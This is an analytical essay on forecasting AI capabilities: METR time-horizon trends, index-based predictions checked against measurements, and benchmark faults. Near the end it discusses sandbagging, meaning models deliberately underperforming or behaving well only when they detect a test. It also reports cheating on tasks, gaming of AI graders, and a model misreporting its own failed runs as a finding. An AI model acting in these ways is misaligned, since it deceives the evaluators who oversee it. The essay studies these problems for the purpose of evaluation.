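In early 2025, some forecasters saw reasons to expect a sharp jump from much larger reinforcement-learning runs. Greenblatt found the arguments reasonably compelling and wrote that such progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was under two and a half hours. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the long-run trend, but there was no very large jump.

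Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made the opposite error in January 2026 when she predicted the frontier's 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

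The difficult part was deciding how much to raise it, because the three trends give very different results when each is extended 400 days from METR's revised figure for Opus 4.5, which was 320 minutes in late November 2025.

| Trend used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 120 hours |

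All three calculations use the same measure and starting point, but the forecaster's choice of which years to include changes the answer more than fivefold. Cotra's median was close to the slowest trend, and her 80th percentile was slightly below the middle one.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Writing in March, Cotra judged her forecast much too low. The measurement alone was weak evidence for this because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. At the rate since 2023, the trend would have reached eight hours by February, which is well inside the interval, and the interval covers about 16 months of progress.

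Cotra gave more weight to the individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and solved four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

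She also suggested that the horizon might grow faster than exponentially, because long projects are often easier to divide than short tasks. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A project that takes one person a month usually splits into parts that several people could do at once. If models can manage projects this way, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger ones. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

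Estimates for the newest models also depended increasingly on METR's analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A correction that lowers recent estimates more than earlier ones also lowers the estimated growth rate.

METR published new results with longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

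If a working week means 40 hours, the result is well above the median of Cotra's January forecast and equal to its 80th percentile, but less than half of her March guess. Extending the trend since 2023 gives 44 hours, which is the closest forecast. The comparison is rough because the year wasn't over and METR had changed its tasks. The previous change of tasks moved GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, though the model was the same. Still, on these figures, Cotra's January forecast was too low and her March guess was probably too high.

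### When the rate of progress changes

Extrapolation assumes that progress will continue at its past rate, or at least that the rate will keep changing in the same way. That assumption could fail because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of this effect at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

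If the rate really has doubled, a forecast based on the earlier period will predict each new capability too late. An advance predicted to take a year will arrive in six months. The time horizon trend has changed less, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is only about a sixth shorter than the 131 days METR found in January. Both results could be right, because one concerns a single company and the other the whole frontier. Outsiders can't easily check the larger estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

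Mowshowitz puts this acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario that had overestimated coding scores 15 months earlier. The scenario has therefore erred in both directions so far, and anyone who lowered their expectations in August 2025 because of the SWE-bench result would have moved them further from what happened next.

### Forecasts for work that computers can't grade

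METR's trend comes from tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models may improve faster on them than on other work. For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

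The gap may be very large in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% horizons METR would find, and compared these with horizons from data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the estimates from the index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimate for the whole frontier on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend would predict.

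Some of this difference may come from the measurements. Naam discusses the objection that companies' staff sometimes give a model impossible tasks. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to these. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% were impossible, it would have to complete all the others. The human times may also differ, since a company's engineers know their own code and work faster than METR's contractors. The longer horizons in the comparison are also predicted from an index rather than measured directly.

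Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the rate since 2023. Measurement problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of that size. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A forecast may be accurate for automatically graded software tasks but badly wrong about how much of a company's work a model can do.

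### From the frontier to a single model

Even with a perfect forecast of the frontier, a developer about to release a model couldn't infer its abilities from the trend, because the trend line follows the record holders. Only 17 of the 33 models in METR's first series were the best of their time, and METR tends to choose notable models, so record holders are a much smaller share of all releases. METR measured a time horizon of 39 minutes for a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's older o3.

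Pimpale and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested the routes on frontier models and also predicted benchmark scores for all later models, including weaker ones.

| What the prediction used | Error for all models |
|---|---|
| First principal component of other benchmark scores | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Predictions from release date had the largest error, more than twice that of predictions from scores on other benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 14.6 points, a prior based on release date is about as informative as ten test questions. If that prior were combined with a quick test that had a standard deviation of 4 points, the test would get 93% of the weight.

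Frontier models also differ in their strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Someone who correctly forecast both the record score and the model that would set it could still have picked the wrong model for a programming job.

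Knowing a model's own horizon leaves a similar gap. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's measured horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success at that length therefore mostly reflects differences between the tasks. A developer worried about one particular two-hour task can't use the trend to determine which third it belongs to.

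## Predictions for single named models checked against measurement

A trend line follows the record-holding models, so forecasters usually start from a model's own benchmark scores when estimating its time horizon. METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some models. Between December 2025 and April 2026, several people published estimates for named models before METR released its results.

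### From a capability index to a time horizon

Most of these forecasters reduced a model's scores to a capability index and then converted the index to a time horizon. Ho and colleagues had already worked out such a conversion. They took the models METR had measured, chose about 60% at random, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the 50% horizon. In minutes, the result is

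horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is the model's estimated capability. For GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, the formula gives about 181 minutes, and METR had measured 137. The horizon doubles each time C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.19, which is about 4.5 points on the published scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives a rule of thumb of 5 points.

That rule has been fairly accurate. GPT-6 Astra's index score of 166 is 16 points above GPT-5's, or 3.2 doublings. Doubling METR's later figure for GPT-5, 3.4 hours, that many times gives about 31 hours. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours.

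The line had an R² of 0.85 on the 40% of models that Ho and colleagues held out. Single benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. This is surprising for a test of software work, and it suggests that a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to how well it predicts the horizon.

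Even with an R² of 0.85, predictions for single models can be far off, because horizons vary so much between models. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's results for 19 models, which range from 4 minutes to 12 hours. Across that range, an R² of 0.85 leaves a residual standard deviation of about 0.65 in the natural logarithm of the horizon, so a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of almost two. A formula with errors this large can easily separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 but may be unable to rank three models released in the same month.

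The index score is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. At 5 points per doubling of the horizon, the top of that interval implies one 2.6 times as long as the bottom does.

### Five forecasts and their results

In December 2025, Epoch AI used its index to predict the horizons of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Mordi reported the predictions and the fit's R² of 0.92 for AIgazine. METR published its result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December and the other two in early February. That month, another forecaster polled their followers about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and METR published its results for both models on 20 February. The table uses METR's figures, which Donahue copied from public data in March 2026, after METR had corrected its modelling mistake.

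| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Measured 50% horizon (95% interval) | Predicted ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Epoch AI) | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours (2.3 to 6.5) | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (Epoch AI) | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours (3.2 to 14.4) | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Epoch AI) | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.7) | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (poll) | 7.9 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (poll) | 8.7 hours | 5.8 hours (3.2 to 14.3) | 1.5 |

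The five predictions were reasonable as estimates of capability level. Their median error was a factor of about 1.5, equivalent to two and a half months of progress at the rate since 2023. Four fell inside METR's interval, and the fifth narrowly missed it.

The predictions were much worse at ranking the models. Epoch AI's predictions put Gemini 3 Pro first and Opus 4.5 last, while METR found GPT-5.2 first and Gemini 3 Pro last, so only one of the three pairs was in the right order. The poll's only pair was in the wrong order. METR's intervals overlap, so some of the measured order could also be wrong. But all the models attempt largely the same tasks, and an unusually easy or hard set would raise or lower all their horizons, so the order is probably more certain than the overlap suggests.

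### Developers' strengths

Part of the December error came from METR changing its tasks. Epoch AI could fit its line only to results from the old suite. GPT-5's horizon is 2.3 hours on that suite and 3.4 hours on the new one. Dividing each model's horizon by GPT-5's on the same suite roughly removes the effect of the change.

| Model | Predicted multiple of GPT-5's horizon | Measured multiple |
|---|---|---|
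| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The predictions for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 now look fairly good, and most of the remaining error comes from Gemini 3 Pro. Uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's index score can explain only part of that error, since even the bottom of the score's interval implies a horizon about 1.5 times GPT-5's.

A likelier cause is Gemini's capability profile. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and Ho and colleagues had found Gemini models stronger on images and weaker on code than their general level implied. An earlier Google model had fallen short in the same way. Epoch AI scored o3 only 2.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should have made o3's horizon about 1.4 times as long. In the METR results that *tdko's Shortform* gives, it was 2.3 times as long. (The index score is for Gemini's March 2025 version and the horizon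 for its June version.)

Selective publication is less likely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's result, because Epoch AI's index does not rely only on scores that developers choose to publish.

Meta's Muse Spark shows how an average can hide this kind of weakness. It scored almost exactly the same as Opus 4.5 on Donahue's version of the index, so Donahue's formula gave it a similar horizon of about 5 hours. It beat the stronger Opus 4.6 on 10 of 19 benchmarks, with large leads on images and health questions, but was behind on several tests of agents, which matter most for METR's tasks. Donahue pointed this out but still published the 5-hour estimate because the formula can't account for it.

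Task length also mattered for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally measured the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at 80% on the same suite, so Opus 4.5 was only slightly ahead at that success rate, much as the index implied. Its large lead at 50% depended on long tasks, and the old suite had only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more.

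The new suite has 31 such tasks, though METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. On this suite, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 at 50% success fell from 111% to 44%, so measurement noise probably explains much of the apparent prediction error.

### Few scores, chosen by the developer

The forecaster who ran the February poll also made a statistical estimate. They added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, recalculated the index, and fitted a line to eight models that METR had measured, giving the strongest models up to twice the weight of the weakest. The estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex was close to the poll's answer, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above it.

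The estimates relied on only four scores for Opus 4.6 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, which is one fewer than Epoch AI requires. Both models had scores on only one of the same benchmarks, a test of command-line work called Terminal-Bench 2.0. Codex scored 65% on it and Opus scored 63%. The high estimate for Opus came mainly from one excellent result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

The forecaster suspected that both developers had published their best results, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster repeated the calculation, ARC-AGI-2 looked easier and SWE-bench Pro, on which Codex had a score, looked harder. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model's scores had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out well ahead of both, at 11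 hours.

This happened because the index estimates difficulties and capabilities together. In its formula, a score s on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α implies a capability of

C = D + logit(s)/α.

If new results lower D by 0.2, the capability implied by that one score also falls by 0.2. For a model with four equally weighted scores, overall C then falls by 0.05, which shortens the predicted horizon by 17%. With 26 scores, the number Donahue later had for Opus 4.6, the horizon would fall by less than 3%. In practice, steeper benchmarks count for more, so one result can have a larger effect than these figures suggest.

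METR measured 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The original calculation ranked the two models correctly, but the extra data reversed the order. The forecaster's adjustment for selective publication brought the Codex estimate closer to the measured value than a poll answer of 8.7, but it also lowered the Opus estimate, which ended up too low. If selective publication had been the main source of error, both models should have done worse on METR's tests than forecast, but only Codex did.

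Donahue cites evidence of a related problem: developers report higher scores than independent testers find. In 180 pairs of results, developers' scores were higher by an average of 1.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.58 to 1.74). On a benchmark with a slope of 4, an extra 1.13 points lengthens the predicted horizon by about 4% if the score is near 50% but by about a quarter if it is near 95%, so small exaggerations matter most for the strongest models. They are still too small to explain the February errors, and the comparison can't show how a model would have done on tests its developer left out.

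Anthropic's models also show that a correction for the developer may not last. In the February fit, they had done slightly worse on METR's tests than their index scores implied, and several OpenAI models had done better. Opus 4.6 then did better than its score implied, and GPT-5.3 Codex did worse. Donahue's later formula, fitted to data that included Opus 4.6, put its time horizon at about 9 hours, a quarter less than METR measured. Lowering that estimate because of Anthropic's record would have made it less accurate.

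### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was harder to predict because it was stronger than every model in the data. Donahue published an estimate of about 16 hours that day, using the public scores of 14 earlier models. The line fitted those models with an R² of 0.977. When Donahue left out one model at a time and predicted it from the others, the median error was 9%.

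These checks provide little evidence about predictions for a stronger model. Donahue also fitted six kinds of curve to all 19 models, and the estimates for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The highest came from a quadratic with an R² of 0.959 and the lowest from a cubic with an R² of 0.978, so quality of fit was not enough to choose between them. Predictions from single benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours, and Mythos Preview had scored higher on all six benchmarks than any model used to fit the line.

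*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026), by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, used a different index, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. The consultant read the values off a plot Anthropic had published and fitted a line with an R² above 0.99. The line predicted time horizons of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7.

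When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. The consultant repeated the analysis with the new values in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. The change of evaluations alone lowered the estimate for Mythos Preview by 16%, to 33.8 hours, and the estimate for Opus 4.7 to 15.4 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.8 was 20.0 hours.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It also inferred that the horizon was probably at least 40 hours, because Anthropic reported that the model had passed two of three research tasks that would take an expert longer than that. Donahue had argued that such narrow tasks aren't comparable with METR's, and Anthropic's earlier results support this. On one of the two tasks, speeding up a piece of code, Opus 4.6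 achieved a 190-fold speedup, less than Opus 4.5's 252-fold, although METR measured a horizon more than twice as long for Opus 4.6.

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May.

| Estimate for Mythos Preview | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, from public scores | about 16 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Anthropic's index, 25 evaluations | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
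| Anthropic's index, 11 evaluations | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 87 hours | none |
| METR's measurement of the early version | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | 3.1 hours |

The 50% result rules out only the estimate of 87 hours. The estimates of 16, 34 and 40 hours all fall within its interval. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Very few of the tasks would take a person longer than that, and the longest would take 30 hours. Mythos Preview was beyond the range in which METR could check a forecast.

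The 80% horizon was still measurable. Donahue's estimate of 2.7 hours was 13% too low, and the consultant's original estimate of 5.5 hours was 77% too high. However, METR had tested a version from February or March, while both forecasts relied on results for the version that Anthropic announced in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the April version as much stronger in cybersecurity. The consultant thought a similar gap was plausible in software engineering and concluded that METR's measurement was not a valid test of the forecast.

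This is a fair objection, but the two versions would have to differ a lot for the forecast to be right. Going from 3.1 hours to 5.5 takes 0.8 of a doubling, or about three and a half months of progress at the frontier's rate since 2023. Reaching the revised estimate of 4.6 hours would take about two and a half months. The versions were only one or two months apart, so the forecast from Anthropic's index was probably somewhat too high even for the April version. If the April version was stronger, Donahue's estimate would be further off, because it was already below the early version's result.

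That May, METR listed Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon, so the consultant's forecast for it could not be compared with a result either.

### Equal index scores and unequal work

METR's tasks, like most benchmarks, have answers that a computer can grade. Epoch AI has also tested models on work from its own office. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to employees. A model's score is the share of those standards its work meets, and only 100% would justify handing the task over. In the October round, Epoch gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

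Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. Lee had put them two points apart on the ECI, so they were close on both the index and the office tasks. In November, Epoch AI tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The two successors lead the index and roughly tie on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

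Nobody had published a forecast for these tasks, but someone relying on the index would have expected little difference between the two models. That expectation would have been wrong about the models' profiles, although the index was consistent with both being among the strongest available. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a record score of 174.

GPT-6.2 Astra also improved on benchmarks without scoring higher on office work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra on that index, but both models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's office tasks. The rounds of testing may not have used identical tasks, and replacing easy tasks with harder ones would hide some improvement. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

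With only 11 tasks, chance could account for part of the 17-point gap. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the true gap could easily be as small as 5 points or as large as 30.

Another possible cause is that GPT-6.2 Astra learned to satisfy automatic graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, its benchmark scores would overstate its usefulness for office work graded by people.

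Other results show that this explanation is incomplete. Artificial Analysis had people rate interactive 3D scenes built by different models, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first there, although it did badly at software engineering. The choice of tasks can therefore reverse the order of the two models, even when people do the grading.

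Epoch AI's tasks also require the model to make decisions that a benchmark's designers have usually made in advance. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

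## Errors in the direct test

When a prediction and a test result disagree, either could be wrong. If their errors are random and independent, the variance of the gap between them is

t² + s²,

where t² is the variance of the prediction's error and s² is the variance of the test's error. Suppose predictions differ from measured scores by a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test itself has a random error of 4 points. The predictions' own error is then only 3 points, since 25 − 16 = 9. Random error shrinks when testers add questions or repeat the run. Many test errors aren't random, though. A faulty setup or a badly written question pushes every run in the same direction, and repeating the test won't reveal it.

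### Weak elicitation

A model can fail a task because the software around it is poor. Pimpale and colleagues measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified at 33%, using a simple agent that stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens and did not choose among several attempts. Better software raised the score to 62.2%. The best setups usually give the model more computing time and often include prompts written for this benchmark, with steps for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

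The lower score underestimates what a determined user could get from the model. The higher score may overestimate how well the model would do on new software problems, because some of the improvement comes from the designers' knowledge of the benchmark. METR deals with this by adjusting its setup on a small group of practice tasks, then running the model on a separate, larger group. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

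Direct tests could still underestimate a model's capabilities in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits that February and retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher. A forecast that looked too high in January could therefore have looked accurate a month later.

Some organisations test every model with the same setup. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does this on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, using an agent that has only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the first large runs exposed faults in the testing framework, which CAIS then fixed. A shared setup makes comparisons between models fairer, but it may suit one developer's models better than another's, and all of them would probably score higher with tailored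 setups. Someone checking a model against a safety threshold needs the score from the strongest setup available.

### Too few hard tasks

A test is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure how good they are. METR estimates that only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more, so it could say little more about the early version of Claude Mythos Preview than that its time horizon was at least 16 hours.

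Adding short tasks would barely help to measure a long horizon. The information a task provides about a model's horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task and about a 99% chance on a four-minute one, so the short task provides only a twentieth as much information. With just five long tasks, the result depends heavily on luck. A model that can do 90% of such tasks will pass all five 59% of the time, and one that can do 70% will do so 17% of the time.

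METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues conclude in its November 2026 update that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". People take a long time to attempt long tasks, and they often fail. METR's original analysis uses only the times of people who succeeded, so a task that several experts failed looks easier than it was. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%, equivalent to about seven to ten weeks of progress at the frontier's rate since 2023.

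### Faulty grading and remembered answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create 18 months earlier. In each of the 500 tasks, the model receives a description of a bug but not the tests that grade its fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required the fix to be written in a particular way. In one case, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, so many correct fixes failed. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

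That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, so it solved either about 97% of the other tasks or some of the flawed ones. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% was higher than a model could score without lucky guesses or inside knowledge, so its six-point miss is weak evidence against their method.

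Some models had seen a test's questions or answers in training, which is called *contamination*. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. If it solved all 31 from memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score.

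OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This shows that they had seen part of the benchmark, but not how much that raised their scores.

A test that rejects correct answers lowers every model's score but often leaves the ranking roughly intact. Contamination can change the ranking, because it favors models whose training data included more of the answers. BenchPress predicts published scores, so its predictions will reproduce the effects of both faults.

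OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there, but by July it had withdrawn that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI guards against such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the records of all changes made after the bug report and blocking network access.

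Grading can also be too lenient. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these fixes. Four reviewers is a small sample, and they covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but the result means that the benchmark makes errors in both directions. A score of 80% could include poor fixes that passed and leave out correct ones that were rejected, and nobody has measured both errors on the same tasks.

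### Tests that measure something else

A correctly graded test can still be a poor guide to the ability someone cares about. Evaluators call this a lack of *validity*, and it is a familiar problem with time horizons. METR (2026) found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. One cause is that models process images poorly. A developer who used the software horizon to predict performance on these tasks would greatly overestimate it, even if METR had measured the software horizon perfectly.

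The question is more serious for biology tests, because developers use them to judge whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

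The participants were 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had ordinary internet access. The rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

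Someone predicting from the written tests would have expected a larger benefit. The participants' experience suggests some reasons. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Beginners also had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial therefore measured the model and its user together, and skilled users might have got more from the same models.

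The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that even a true doubling of the completion rate, from about 7% to 13%, would have produced a statistically significant result less than half the time. People with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the procedures' 22 steps. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harm and a large benefit. They planned that analysis only after the trial.

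The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so the result can't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026, just as a written test score can't be applied to laboratory work. A trial like this takes months, and developers release new models faster than that. For most models, they will have to infer practical usefulness from written tests and an occasional trial of an older, related model.

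### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. It might do this if training had led it to avoid results that bring restrictions or further training. The concern has grown because models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and developers have reported comments about this in models' written reasoning.

Most capability tests are obviously tests, but a model can recognise one and still perform at its full ability, so recognition alone doesn't make the score wrong. Recognition matters more in tests of propensities, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

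Evidence on sandbagging in released models is limited. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. But a model's written reasoning may be incomplete, and outsiders have to rely on the developer's answers. METR expects the approach to need considerable work as models improve.

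The same review found many cases of cheating, where a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. Unlike sandbagging, cheating raises a model's score, so it can hide a weakness. When METR measures time horizons, it searches for suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, and several people check those runs before METR changes a result.

### Using a prior to check a test

A prediction can help evaluators find these errors, because a score far from the prediction gives them a reason to check the test. In the opening example, the developer predicted 70 for the small model and measured 62. With standard deviations of 3 points for the prediction and 4 for the test, measured scores should fall around 70 with a standard deviation of 5. The 62 was only 1.6 standard deviations low, so the developer could combine it with the prediction. A score of 50 would be four standard deviations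 low, and the developer would need to check the test setup before combining the two.

Suppose that one run in 20 has a serious fault and that scores from faulty runs average about 50, with a standard deviation of 15. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular result came from a faulty run.

| Measured score | Probability of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| 62 | 4% |
| 58 | 21% |
| 55 | 60% |
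| 50 | 98% |

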